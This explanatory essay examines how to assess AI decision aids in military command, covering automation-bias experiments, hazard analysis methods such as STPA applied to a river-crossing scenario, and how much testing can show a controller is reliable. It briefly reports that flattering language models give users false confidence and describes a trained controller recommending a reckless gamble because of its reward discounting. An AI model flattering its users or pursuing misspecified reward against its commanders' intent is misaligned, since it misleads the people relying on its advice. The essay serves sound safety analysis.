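A reviewer can sometimes catch an error even under time pressure. In 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported an American missile launch, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. He had only minutes to decide, but he had reasons for doubt that did not come from the warning system. A real attack would probably have involved many more missiles than the handful the system reported, and ground radar had not confirmed the launch. The crew that fired on the Tornado had a comparable amount of time but very little other information to check their screen against.

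In September 2026, witnesses raised a similar concern with the US Congress, saying that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). A rule that a human must approve each strike doesn't specify how long the human has to decide, what other information they can check, or what happens to an officer who keeps refusing.

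### Experiments on automation bias

Cases show that review can fail but not how often, partly because newspapers rarely report on reviewers who correct a mistake. Experiments can measure how often review fails because the researcher decides when the machine will be wrong. They study automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. This bias causes errors of omission, when people miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it, and errors of commission, when they follow the machine's advice even though other evidence contradicts it.

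*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) reports the largest experiment in a security setting. A representative sample of 9,000 adults in nine countries had to identify military aircraft as friendly or hostile. Some participants received advice from either a human analyst or an AI system and could then change their answers. Horowitz and Kahn registered their hypotheses in advance, which prevents researchers from choosing a theory to fit the results.

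The main finding was that people's response to AI advice varied with how much they knew about AI. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice, those with a little more knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. How much people relied on the adviser also depended on the difficulty of the task, their confidence in themselves and whether the adviser was described as highly competent.

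This suggests that a short introductory course could leave soldiers more trusting than no course. But Horowitz and Kahn did not assign knowledge at random, so people who know a lot about AI may differ in other ways, such as being generally more careful. The participants were also members of the public, and misidentifying an aircraft in the survey put no lives at risk. Officers with years of training might do better, although they might also be tired, frightened and short of time.

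*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) measured how much a computer aid can harm performance in a laboratory task. Eighty students did a simulated flying task with instruments that were always right, and half also had a computer that monitored the instruments for them. When the computer failed to flag an event, students who had it responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for those without it. When the computer recommended a wrong action, students followed it about 65 percent of the time, even though the instruments contradicted it.

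If these students were reviewing a controller, the second result would correspond to a d of about 0.35. That figure doesn't transfer to a headquarters, where several trained people may look at a decision. It is still a useful warning, because the students had perfect evidence and a real staff has to work with partial and contradictory reports.

In *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task* (2007), Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman had participants pair friendly units with enemy targets under time pressure, using automation that was right either 60 or 80 percent of the time. Participants decided faster when the automation was right. When the 80 percent version was wrong, their accuracy fell more if it had recommended a decision than if it had only organised the information. When the 60 percent version was wrong, accuracy fell by a similar amount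 in both cases.

So d can fall as a tool gets better, because people have less reason to check it. Suppose an upgrade cuts a controller's error rate from 3 percent to 1 percent, and the staff trust it more and check it less, so that d falls from 0.8 to 0.4. The rate of uncorrected errors stays at 0.6 percent (0.03 × 0.2 before the upgrade and 0.01 × 0.6 after). No experiment shows that the two effects cancel exactly. But any estimate that combines a new controller's p with an old controller's d will be too optimistic if trust has grown since d was measured.

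Defense One (2026) reports that researchers at the Wharton School found that users spent less and less time checking a language model's results and relied on its judgement even when they knew it was wrong. The researchers called this "cognitive surrender". A separate paper from Princeton found that models that flatter their users give them false confidence. A planning tool that praises the commander's favourite option could therefore make the commander less likely to notice that option's flaws.

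### When distrust does the damage

Officers who are told to be suspicious of every output may also reject good advice. The War Zone describes DARPA tests in which at least one fighter pilot switched off an AI assistant before it could help, convinced that it would endanger the aircraft.

The formula leaves this out, but adding it is easy. Let f be the chance that review replaces a correct output with a wrong one. The chance that the final decision is wrong becomes

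p(1 − d) + (1 − p)f

If the controller is wrong 3 percent of the time (p = 0.03) and review corrects 80 percent of those errors (d = 0.8), the error rate falls to 0.6 percent, provided the reviewer never rejects a correct output (f = 0). If the reviewer wrongly rejects 3 percent of correct outputs, the error rate is 3.5 percent, which is worse than no review. Review breaks even when f is about 2.5 percent. This calculation assumes that rejecting a correct output always leads to a wrong decision, but a reviewer who rejects one sound crossing site may well choose another. Even so, a more accurate controller produces more correct outputs that a reviewer could wrongly reject.

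The important measure is how well officers can tell correct outputs from wrong ones. An exercise that rewards them for finding planted errors will raise d, the share of wrong outputs they reject, but it may also raise f, the share of correct outputs they reject, without anyone noticing. To measure both, an army has to mix correct and wrong outputs and record what the officers do with each.

### What training and experience change

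*Misuse of automated decision aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008) provides some of the best evidence that training helps. The researchers trained 24 engineering students to run a simulated industrial process with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Some students saw the aid make mistakes during training, and others did not. The researchers later measured how much information each student looked up before accepting a diagnosis, and then had the aid give a false one.

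The students who had experienced mistakes in training checked the aid's advice significantly more thoroughly. Students who followed the false diagnosis tended to be those who had checked the least. But better training did not remove the risk, and with only 24 participants, the study could not measure precisely how many wrong decisions the training prevented. A headquarters could still easily try this approach. Staff learn to stop checking a tool that performs perfectly in every exercise, so an exercise should sometimes include a wrong recommendation like the flooded ford.

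General experience is less protective. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, found automation bias among experts as well as beginners, and in teams as well as individuals. It concluded that neither training nor instructions could prevent the bias. This is consistent with the Bahner result if practice with a machine's failures makes automation bias less common without eliminating it. Hawley's account of Patriot supports distinguishing such practice from general training, because the crews had plenty of training but little practice in doubting the system.

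Making officers personally answerable for the result may not stop them from acting on a wrong output. *Automation Bias: Decision Making and Performance in High-Tech Cockpits* (1998), by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, reports a test of accountability with professional airline pilots in a flight simulator. Telling pilots that they would have to account for their performance made no significant difference. Pilots who already felt responsible for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors, but this may only mean that careful pilots feel responsible.

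The same pilots also tended to "remember" instrument readings that confirmed the machine's advice when no such readings had appeared. An officer could likewise sign for a recommendation while mistakenly believing they had checked it. To measure its d, an army therefore has to plant errors, as the experimenters did, and count how many get through, because it can't rely on signatures or on what its reviewers recall.

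## Finding the failures in advance

An army that plants errors in an exercise first has to decide which errors to plant. Engineers make that choice with hazard analysis, a systematic search for the ways a system can cause a loss. They developed most of its methods for missiles, aircraft and nuclear reactors, whose parts they can list. A learned controller has no useful parts list, because it can recommend the flooded ford even when every number in its policy is exactly as training left it.

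### From a part to its effects

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) begins with the parts. Analysts take each one in turn, write down the ways it can fail, and follow each failure forward to its effect on the whole system. A few lines for the river crossing might look like this:

| Part | How it can fail | Effect on the operation |
|---|---|---|
| River gauge | Sticks at last week's level | The map shows the southern ford as open |
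| Radio relay | Loses power | Reports from the far bank arrive late |
| Bridge section | Cracks under load | The reserve can't cross |
| Learned controller | Gives a wrong recommendation | Anything from a wasted hour to the loss of the brigade |

A reader can work out a remedy from each of the entries for the gauge, the relay and the bridge, such as a second gauge or a spare battery. The controller's entry is too broad for this, because "a wrong recommendation" covers every mistake the controller could make. Splitting the controller into smaller parts doesn't help much, since those parts are numbers and changing one usually makes very little difference.

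According to Leveson and Thomas (2018), who developed a rival method, analysing parts separately works only if the parts operate independently, behave the same alone as they do together, and don't feed back on each other. Analysts must also be able to study the parts' interactions two at a time. A headquarters with a learned controller can easily violate the feedback condition. If the controller favours the northern site, the staff sends its drones there, the drones find more to report, and the extra reports make the controller more confident in that site. An analyst who examined the drones and the controller separately would find nothing wrong with either.

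### From a loss to its causes

A fault tree runs in the opposite direction. The analyst puts a loss at the top and works down to the events that could produce it, joining them with OR where any one is enough and with AND where all of them have to happen. Part of a tree for the river crossing might be:

- The bridgehead falls because the reserve is missing (OR)
  - No order reaches the reserve in time (AND)
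    - The controller wrongly advises holding the reserve back
    - The staff accepts the advice
  - The order arrives but the reserve can't cross (OR)
    - The bridge is down
    - The vehicles have no fuel

The earlier estimate of mission risk used a 3 percent error rate for this decision and a review that catches one error in five. If every error were wrong advice to hold, the branch about the missing order would have a probability of 0.03 × 0.8, or 2.4 percent. But that figure is right only if the staff misses this error as often as it misses errors in general. If the controller and the staff rely on the same outdated map, the staff will almost always miss the error. A backup controller that runs on the same model has the same weakness, as the experiment with paired software agents showed.

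A more basic objection, from Leveson and Thomas, is that these probabilities treat failures as random, although software and people don't fail at random. A controller that misreads high water may misread it every time. Its failure can still be given a probability, but that is the probability of meeting high water, which changes with the season. If an enemy can trigger the weakness, the probability also depends on what the enemy knows.

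*Evaluation of the Safety Risks in Developing and Implementing Automated Battle Management* (Cruz, Hoopes and colleagues, 2021) uses fault trees to study AI tools that would advise crews on air and missile defence. The work, done at the Naval Postgraduate School, covers three scenarios. In the first, a crew distrusts the tool's plan for stopping a ballistic missile. In the second, a destroyer's software has seen only harmless surveillance drones and ignores a small armed swarm. In the third, two tools, one serving a strategic headquarters and the other an airfield, recommend engaging different threats.

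The scenarios produced 29 failure modes. All of them involve the step in which the software and the crew turn data into a decision, rather than the sensors or launchers alone. This is partly because the team chose scenarios to explore trust, training data and conflicting advice. Fifteen of the failure modes involve the AI's programming, and their trees tend to stop too early to be useful. One branch ends at "faulty base algorithms for AI", which is no more informative to a developer than the controller's entry in the FMEA table. Only two failure modes are labelled "adversarial attack", although the team describes an enemy who sends harmless drones past a ship until its software learns to ignore them.

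Cruz and colleagues called the risks "unquantifiable" because the tools were hypothetical. They acknowledged rating the risks from experience, but their ratings were inconsistent. In their conclusion, they rate the probability of biased advice as low in one passage and medium-high in the final risk chart.

### Scenarios with probabilities

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) replaces such ratings with numbers. The US nuclear regulator has used it since the 1970s, and *Quantifying System Resilience Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment Techniques* (Smith and Allensworth, 2019) explains how it applies to a military mission. Analysts start from an event that disturbs the mission, such as an attack. They list the questions that the outcome then depends on, assign a probability to each answer, and follow every sequence of answers to an end state, which may be success, partial success or loss of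 the mission. When there is no direct data for a probability, they can estimate it by building a fault tree, running a physics model or asking an expert.

The following figures for the river crossing are invented:

| Question | Probability of yes |
|---|---|
| Does the enemy counter-attack at dawn? | 0.3 |
| Does the controller advise committing the reserve in time? | 0.9 |
| If not, does the staff get the reserve committed anyway? | 0.4 |
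| Can the bridge carry the reserve? | 0.95 |

If the enemy attacks, the order goes out in time with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.94, and the reserve gets across with probability 0.94 × 0.95 = 0.893. If the bridgehead always falls to a counter-attack when the reserve is missing, the chance of losing it is 0.3 × (1 − 0.893), or 3.2 percent.

That figure is too low, because an enemy who plans to counter-attack will probably shell the bridge first. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, calls the treatment of such dependencies critical. The basic rule is

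p(A and B) = p(A) × p(B given A)

so the analyst needs the chance that the bridge is usable given a counter-attack, which is lower than its chance on an average night. If it is 0.7, the risk of losing the bridgehead rises to 10 percent.

The 0.9 for the controller is the hardest figure to defend, but the calculation can be useful even if that figure is wrong. With the bridge at 0.7, a controller that gives the right advice only half the time would bring the risk to 15 percent, and a perfect controller would still leave it at 9 percent. As long as the controller is right more than about 56 percent of the time, the brigade gains more from restoring the bridge's chances to 0.95 than from perfecting the controller, so a commander could act without knowing the controller's exact error rate.

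To compare two controllers, however, a buyer needs their actual error rates. Paté-Cornell argues that analysts can combine tests, engineering models, expert judgement and experience with similar systems to give a sound probability to an event that has never happened. Early analysts of nuclear power plants, for example, drew on experience with the Navy's submarine reactors. The system most similar to a new controller is usually its previous version, but retraining can change a controller's behaviour in ways nobody intended. Smith and Allensworth warn that past data predict the future only as far as the conditions that produced them still apply. Even a precise estimate can be far off. Leveson and Thomas cite a manufacturer that calculated that cells in its aircraft batteries would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but in 2013 two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks.

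A PRA can also show the range of possible losses, which matters to a commander who would give up some average gain to avoid a small chance of losing the brigade. Paté-Cornell points out that an AI system advising on risk has to reflect the decision-maker's attitude to risk. Standard reinforcement learning maximises average reward, so unless the designers build caution into the reward or the training, the controller may recommend a gamble that the commander would refuse.

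American defence programmes often condense such estimates into a risk matrix, a grid of probability against severity. Gregorian and Yoo (2021), in *A System-Theoretic Approach to Risk Analysis*, a thesis by two serving officers, argue that hazards nobody can quantify tend to be left out of the matrix and later cause accidents. They replace probability with a rating of how well the safeguards work, on a scale that covers design changes, detection with a response, and training and procedures. Staff can judge this more easily than a probability, but it doesn't measure how often a hazard arises. A strong safeguard against something that happens daily may still leave more risk than a weak one against something that almost never happens.

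### Failures with nothing broken

Leveson and Thomas describe a test in which a Navy pilot tried to fire a dummy missile at the aircraft in front. The aircraft's software could substitute another missile if the selected one was badly placed. An antenna stood between the dummy and the target, so the software fired a live missile from a better position. The pilot followed the plan and the software worked as its designers intended, so an analyst looking for a broken part would have found none.

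Their method, system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), looks for failures of this kind. It treats safety as a matter of control, and in outline it goes like this:

1. State the losses to prevent, and the hazards, which are conditions of the system that would lead to a loss in bad enough circumstances.
2. Draw the control structure: who directs whom, and what information comes back.
3. For each order or command, work out when it would be unsafe.
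4. Explain how each unsafe action could come about, and write a requirement that would prevent it.

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) covers people as well as software, and a team can start it before the system exists. Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison STPA found all the scenarios that older methods found and many more, at lower cost. Because they developed the method, a buyer should give more weight to comparisons by people with no stake in it.

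STPA suits a learned controller better than FMEA does, because an analyst can identify which recommendations would be dangerous without knowing how the policy produces them. The last step, working out how an unsafe command might arise, is harder for a learned controller than for ordinary software. An analyst can read the rules in ordinary software, but nobody can read a trained policy that way, so the analyst has to infer the causes from how the controller was trained and how it behaves in tests.

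### Committing the reserve

The decision to commit the reserve carried about two-fifths of the mission risk in the earlier estimate, so it is a sensible place to try STPA. A short analysis might start from two losses:

- L-1: The brigade fails to take or hold the ridge.
- L-2: The brigade suffers casualties that the commander had ruled out.

Three hazards could lead to them:

- H-1: The bridgehead has too few troops to hold against the force attacking it. [L-1, L-2]
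- H-2: The reserve is bunched together in the open within range of enemy artillery. [L-2]
- H-3: The brigade has no uncommitted force left while the enemy still has one. [L-1]

The control structure runs from the controller through the staff and the commander to the units:

| Who | What they pass on | What they rely on |
|---|---|---|
| Learned controller | Advice to the staff to commit or hold, with a confidence figure | The shared map and the latest unit reports |
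| Staff | A recommendation to the commander | The controller's advice, the same map, the commander's intent |
| Commander | An order to the reserve to cross, wait or halt | Staff briefings, radio calls from the bridgehead |
| Reserve and bridging units | Reports of position, losses and the state of the bridge | What they can see |

At the top, the commander directs the staff and the staff directs the controller, so the controller's advice counts as feedback rather than control under the handbook's definitions. Leveson and Thomas say that confusing the two rarely changes the results, because a later step also covers missing and late feedback.

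Drawing a system's structure can expose a flaw before any further analysis. In the targeting system behind the Minab strike, an analyst entered a warning about the building into a tool with no link to the target database. A diagram could have shown that missing link, but only if someone had thought to include the tool, which is easier to see in hindsight.

STPA distinguishes four ways in which an order can be unsafe. For the order to commit the reserve, they might be:

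| Kind of unsafe action | When it is unsafe | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | Enemy armour is attacking and the bridgehead can't hold alone | H-1 |
| Given wrongly | The attack is a feint and the main enemy force hasn't moved | H-3 |
| Too early or too late | Before the bridge can carry vehicles, or after the bridgehead has begun to collapse | H-2, H-1 |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | Half the reserve is still on the near bank, or the bridgehead is already secure and more units keep crossing | H-1, H-3 |

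The last kind applies only to actions that take time, such as moving a reserve across a river, which can take hours. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) suggests that errors of timing and duration could be especially hard to overcome when an AI works at a different speed from the people controlling it. A controller that updates its advice every minute can change that advice many times while one column of vehicles is crossing.

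The next step is to explain how these unsafe orders could come about. Suppose the bridging unit reports every half hour. It reports the bridge open at 4:00, and a shell damages it at 4:10. At 4:15 the controller detects enemy armour, still has the bridge recorded as open and advises committing the reserve. A staff officer checks the advice against the map, which also shows the bridge as open, and the commander gives the order. By the time the 4:30 report arrives, forty vehicles are waiting on the near bank under artillery fire (H-2). The order was unsafe even though the bridging unit reported on schedule, the controller used the latest data and the officer made the required check. This leads to a requirement that nobody orders the reserve across unless the bridging unit has confirmed the state of the bridge within the last five minutes.

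Another loss scenario starts with how the controller was trained. At midnight a small enemy force probes the bridgehead. Committing the reserve would gain ground quickly, while holding it back would protect against a larger attack at dawn. The controller makes one decision a minute, and its developers trained it with a discount factor of 0.99 per decision, so a point gained at midnight outweighs a loss of 20 points five hours later. The controller recommends committing the reserve, the staff sees the fight going well and agrees, and no reserve is left when the main attack comes (H-3). The developers must therefore test the controller on battles in which the main attack comes hours after a probe, and score it by who holds the ridge at the end.

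An analyst who studied only the headquarters at work would probably stop at "the controller gave bad advice" and miss the discount that somebody chose months earlier. Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, surveyed 31 papers and found that most model only the system in operation. In their table, two of the 31 also cover development. Their own version of STPA adds control loops for the people who build the simulator, set the reward and train the model.

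Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, also cover development. They applied STPA to three AI systems, one of which used reinforcement learning, and found that the steps carried over with a few adaptations. This finding comes from their own experience with the analysis, so it is evidence that STPA can be used on such systems but not that it predicts their failures. According to *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), engineers have only recently begun to apply STPA to the most advanced AI systems, so a longer track record may take time.

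### Testing a trained drone for hazards

Listing unsafe actions doesn't show how often a trained policy would take them. Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026), in *RL-STPA*, combine STPA with experiments to find out. The US Army funded the work as part of a project on safety-critical armaments. The method has three main elements:

- Analysts divide the mission into subtasks and test the policy on each one. Training still covers the whole mission, because behaviour that links the phases might otherwise disappear.
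- They disturb the conditions step by step, for example with sensor noise, delayed inputs, wind or fog, and record where the policy starts to fail.
- They use the results to set limits on where the policy may operate, or to change the reward and the training conditions, and then repeat the tests.

Their example is a simulated quadcopter that delivers a package in a forest. It must stay at least 0.25 metres from obstacles and put the package down within half a metre of the target. The team trained it for 20 million steps and divided the mission into flying to the forest, avoiding obstacles, and descending to land. They report results for avoiding obstacles:

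| Condition | Success rate |
|---|---|
| One tree, no wind | 100% |
| Three trees together, no wind | 90% |
| One tree, wind of 2.25 m/s | 100% |
| One tree, wind of 4.5 m/s | 95% |
| One tree, wind of 9 m/s | 55% |
| One tree, wind of 18 m/s | 40% |

In most of the failures, the drone steered away from the tree too weakly or, sometimes in strong wind, too hard. The team concluded that the policy was safe to deploy in winds up to 4.5 metres per second with obstacles like those in training. The team then added training at each wind level and a penalty for flying too close to obstacles.

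The paper leaves out the results of that retraining. The September 2025 briefing by Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, *Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process (RLQP)*, gives the only published figure, an improvement from 55 to 95 percent after training with wind. The two documents differ in some details. The briefing labels the 55 percent case "heavy wind", but the paper calls it medium wind and gives 40 percent for heavy wind. The briefing also says that the drone kept its minimum distance in the baseline condition, while the paper says it broke that limit without crashing.

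If the paper is right about the baseline, the drone scored 100 percent on deliveries while flying closer to the tree than its requirements allowed, so anyone who counted only deliveries would have missed the problem. The team saw it because STPA made them write down the hazard (flying too close) separately from the loss (hitting the tree). A headquarters could do the same by recording how often the reserve was bunched up in the open during an exercise, even if the simulated enemy did not fire.

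The percentages are rough because the team flew the single-tree, three-tree and 9-metre wind tests only 20 times each. The difference between 100 and 90 percent is two flights, and a drone that fails one flight in ten would still complete 20 in a row about 12 percent of the time. But the drop to 55 percent, or 11 flights out of 20, is too large to be luck.

The improvement to 95 percent shows that retraining can repair a flaw once testers have found it. It is weaker evidence that retraining protects against flaws they haven't found, because the new training included the kind of wind used in the test. The Go program KataGo became very good at stopping attacks it had trained on but still lost to new ones.

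Some of this applies directly to the river crossing. A team could divide the operation into the approach, the crossing, the defence of the bridgehead and the use of the reserve. It could then delay the bridge reports by 10, 20 and 30 minutes, hide one enemy battalion, or lower the bridge's capacity, and note when the advice about the reserve becomes unsafe. This would give the commander a usable limit, such as ignoring the controller's advice on the reserve when reports are more than 15 minutes old. If the planner is built on a language model, the team could make many of these changes by editing the prompt, but an army that buys the model from a company may not be able to retrain it.

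Other features of the drone test have no equivalent in command. A limit such as "safe up to 4.5 metres per second" can't be set for the enemy's intentions because, unlike wind, they aren't a single number that an instrument can measure on the day. A drone either clears the tree or doesn't, but experts may disagree about whether holding the reserve was right even after the battle. The phases of a battle are also harder to test separately. The team could start each obstacle test at a fixed distance from a tree, whereas the decision to commit the reserve at dawn depends on losses, delays and choices from throughout the night before.

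The number of tests also grows quickly. Five kinds of disturbance at five levels each make 3,125 combinations, and 20 runs of each would take 62,500 simulated battles. That may be practical on a fast simulator, but not in exercises with human staffs. Senczyszyn and colleagues acknowledge that the analysis assumes an accurate simulation and that dividing up the mission still depends on expert judgement.

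### Where the officer meets the tool

Tests of the policy alone miss failures in the interaction between the machine and the person using it. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, December 2025) proposes a way to look for these failures at the design stage. Analysts draw side-by-side diagrams of what the human and the machine each do, and mark every point where one passes something to the other. At each point, they go through a standard list of failures, adapt it to the task, and trace each failure to its causes and effects.

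The standard list comes from two ways of looking at an exchange. For the human, the analyst considers whether the officer uses the output as the designer intended, misuses it, abuses it or stops using it. For the machine, there are six properties to check:

| Property | What to check in advice about the reserve |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | How often is the advice acceptable? |
| Bias | Do the bad recommendations have a pattern, such as always committing early? |
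| Variability | Does the same situation produce the same advice twice? |
| Stability | Does one small new report reverse the advice? |
| Uncertainty | Does the tool take account of doubtful reports and show its own doubt? |
| Robustness | Does performance fall gradually in unfamiliar conditions, or collapse? |

Larwood and colleagues present the method as suited to an assistant for command and control, but their worked example is an AI tool at a fictional airport that recommends where to fit an unplanned arrival into the landing sequence. The case draws on a real incident in December 2023, when an overloaded air traffic controller missed a chance to give an earlier landing to an aircraft with a fuel emergency. The analysis identified failures in which the recommendations kept changing, made no sense to the operator, or took too long to understand. An operator who can't follow the advice may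 learn to ignore it, even when it is right, or may accept it without understanding it.

The same thing could easily happen with the reserve. Suppose the advice switches between "commit" and "hold" eight times in an hour as reports come in. The staff may stop reading it after the fourth switch and miss the ninth, which is right. Larwood and colleagues mention one remedy, hysteresis, which means changing the output only when the case for a change passes a set margin. This would steady the advice, but it would also delay a correct change. In STPA terms, hysteresis makes one unsafe action less likely (the order is not given because nobody was reading) and another more likely (the order is given too late). Designers would therefore have to set the margin by testing it with officers.

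Larwood and colleagues also suggest monitoring operators for unusual patterns of acceptance, since a staff that accepts every recommendation for a week may have either an excellent tool or stopped checking it. The paper reports no trial of the method, and its lists are deliberately incomplete. The method is probably most useful to a headquarters for making analysts examine each handover separately, because a tool that passes every accuracy test can still be useless to a tired officer with two minutes to read its output.

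### Can a list of hazards ever be complete?

A critic could object that this effort is misdirected, because the failure that loses the war will be one nobody listed. Leveson and Thomas identify four kinds of unsafe action, in which an order is missing, wrong, badly timed or of the wrong length. They call this list "provably complete", but that claim covers only the categories. The situations that could make an order unsafe are unlimited, and analysts find them only by thinking of them or coming across them in tests. Senczyszyn and colleagues say their method can't guarantee finding every loss scenario, and Cruz and colleagues gave up on covering every failure mode for even one missile defence scenario.

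Many requirements also protect against causes that nobody listed, although the critic is right that no list can prove a controller safe. The rule that the bridging unit must confirm the state of the bridge came from a scenario about a shell and a late report, but it works equally well if the cause is a flood, sabotage or an invented fact in a language model's summary. Paté-Cornell similarly advises analysts to work with classes of scenarios, since adding detail to each one makes the number of scenarios unmanageable without necessarily adding useful information. Requirements tied to an effect, such as vehicles queuing at a broken bridge, therefore tend to be more useful than those tied to one cause.

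An army can also roughly estimate how many hazards its analysts have missed, with a method biologists use to count fish. Suppose two teams analyse the same controller independently. One finds 20 hazards, the other finds 25, and 10 appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's hazards, so it probably found about half of all hazards, which suggests a total of about 50. Together the teams have found 35, leaving perhaps 15 unknown. The estimate is likely to be too low, because teams with the same training overlook the same hazards and both find the obvious ones. It would still be a useful warning to a commander who has heard only that the developers fixed all 35 known hazards. Some protection has to work against hazards nobody has identified, which is one argument for run-time assurance, in which a separate monitor checks the controller's outputs during use.

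The list should also grow with experience, especially from near misses, which can reveal failures without a disaster. Paté-Cornell cites the 2010 BP oil well disaster in the Gulf of Mexico, where several near misses came before the blowout and the crew hoped their luck would hold. The false report about the Chinese ship was also a near miss, and analysts can now look for other places where an AI-written document passes from person to person without a label showing the source of its conclusion.

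## How much testing would show that a controller is reliable enough

Hazard analysis helps an army predict particular failures. Testing can show how often a controller fails for any reason, including reasons nobody has thought of, but only if the test is long enough. Ten correct answers in a row are weak evidence of reliability, because a controller that is wrong one time in five would still get all ten right about 11 percent of the time.

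### The arithmetic of a clean record

Let p again be the chance of a wrong output on one occasion of use, or the failure per decision. If the trials are independent and resemble real use, the chance of n correct outputs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers usually reject any value of p that would make a clean record less than 5 percent likely. The highest value they can't reject solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives

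p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

This is the 95 percent upper bound on p. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. Solving for n gives the number of trials each claim needs:

| Claim about failure per decision | Failures allowed | Trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| Below 3% | 0 | 99 |
| Below 1% | 0 | 299 |
| Below 1% | 1 | 473 |
| Below 0.1% | 0 | 2,995 |

Allowing one failure requires 174 more trials but makes the test less likely to reject a good controller. A controller that errs once in 1,000 decisions would pass the 299-trial test only 74 percent of the time, and the 473-trial test 92 percent of the time. The army has to choose between the two tests before it starts, and it has to count how many versions a supplier submits. If a supplier submits ten versions in turn, each with a true error rate of 1 percent, there is a 40 percent chance that at least one gets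 through 299 trials without a failure.

The highest acceptable p depends on the mission and on the quality of review. The river crossing has five decisive choices, and any uncorrected error loses the mission. Without review, keeping the risk of losing the mission this way below 1 percent requires a p of about 0.2 percent, which takes 1,491 clean trials to show. If review catches four errors in five, p can be about 1 percent, and roughly 300 clean trials are enough. But the army then has to test its reviewers too, and a staff that caught 40 of 50 planted errors could still have a true catch rate as low as about 68 percent.

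### Where the trials would come from

An army that collected these trials from its own operations, at five decisive choices per operation, would need 60 operations to reach 299 choices. A division that held two full-scale exercises a year would need 30 years, or 300 years to support the 0.1 percent claim. These estimates are optimistic because the choices within one operation share a map, an enemy and a week's weather, so they provide less evidence than independent trials would.

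Wars provide few trials even for systems that have to act more often. If all nine of Patriot's engagements with ballistic missiles in 2003 succeeded, the upper bound on its failure rate would still be 28 percent.

The best tool's 97 percent score in the DASH-3 experiment is also hard to interpret without knowing how many plans evaluators marked. The true error rate could be as high as 8 percent if they rejected three of 100 plans, or as high as 14 percent if they rejected one of 33.

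Written vignettes are a cheaper source of trials. Each describes a situation and asks the controller for one decision, and a staff could write hundreds in a few months. The vignettes must differ in ways that matter, though. If an army runs 30 vignettes ten times each, it has 300 results, but if the controller always answers a given vignette the same way, the army learns no more about new situations than it would from 30 trials. The upper bound on the failure rate is then 9.5 percent, not 1 percent.

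People must also grade the answers. If three officers spend half an hour on each one, 299 trials take about 450 officer-hours and 2,995 take about 4,500, which is more than two years' work for one person. The graders will make mistakes too. If they recognise only 70 percent of bad recommendations, 299 trials without a recorded failure support an upper bound of about 1.4 percent on the failure rate.

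### Why testing can't show very high reliability

For some systems, no feasible amount of testing can show that they are reliable enough. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered software that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. If the software just met that requirement, testers running one copy would wait an average of 10 billion hours, or more than a million years, for it to fail. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would still wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

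Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking what an observer with no other knowledge should believe after watching a program run for a time t₀ without failure. On their analysis, the chance that it runs for a further time t without failing is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A program that has run without failure has an even chance of failing before it doubles its clean record. Similarly, a controller with 300 clean trials has an even chance of making an error in the next 300, and about a 1.6 percent chance of making one in the five decisive choices of its next operation. An observer who tests a program for 1,000 hours and wants to claim that it typically runs for a million hours before failing must already believe that before the test begins.

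Repairing each fault as it appears improves reliability too slowly to solve the problem. Littlewood and Strigini give data from tests of a command and control system. After 40 failures and repairs, the estimated average time to the next failure was 289 units of running time. After 130, the system had run for nearly 12 times as long in total, but the average was only 3.7 times as long. The most troublesome faults tend to show up first, so later faults take longer to find and repairing them helps less.

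These arguments concern extreme requirements, but an army choosing a crossing site would welcome a failure rate of 0.1 percent. Littlewood and Strigini also observe that military systems often have lower safety requirements than similar civil ones. Protection against an enemy calls for sophisticated technology, which conflicts with the simple, conservative design needed to protect against the system's own faults.

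Butler and Finelli also make an exception for systems that handle inputs slowly but that testers can run quickly. If each test takes a tenth of a second, the testing time falls from a million years for a system with ten inputs a second to 32 years for one with an input every hour, and to 16 days for one with an input every month. A command controller is near the slow end, because decisive choices come a few times per operation. Butler and Finelli warn that slower systems usually take longer to test, and that somebody has to determine whether each answer was right. Judging the answer is much harder for a plan of attack than for the angle of a wing flap.

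### More trials from a simulator

A simulator can supply the missing trials. If a simulated battle takes ten minutes on one computer, 100 computers can run 2,995 battles in about five hours. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) agree that cheap computing has made very long tests feasible. But they point out that other doubts then matter more, such as whether testers can trust the test equipment and the "oracle", the person or program that decides whether an output was right.

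The simulator's omissions, such as floods it never generates, put a floor under the bound. Let u be the share of real decisive situations that the simulator can't produce. In the worst case the controller is wrong in all of them, so after n clean simulated trials the most an army can claim is approximately

p ≤ (1 − u) × 3/n + u

If u is 2 percent, 100 clean trials give a bound of 4.9 percent, 1,000 give 2.3 percent and a million give 2.0 percent. After about a thousand trials, the army would learn more from a few exercises in conditions the simulator lacks. It also has to estimate u by comparing simulated battles with real ones.

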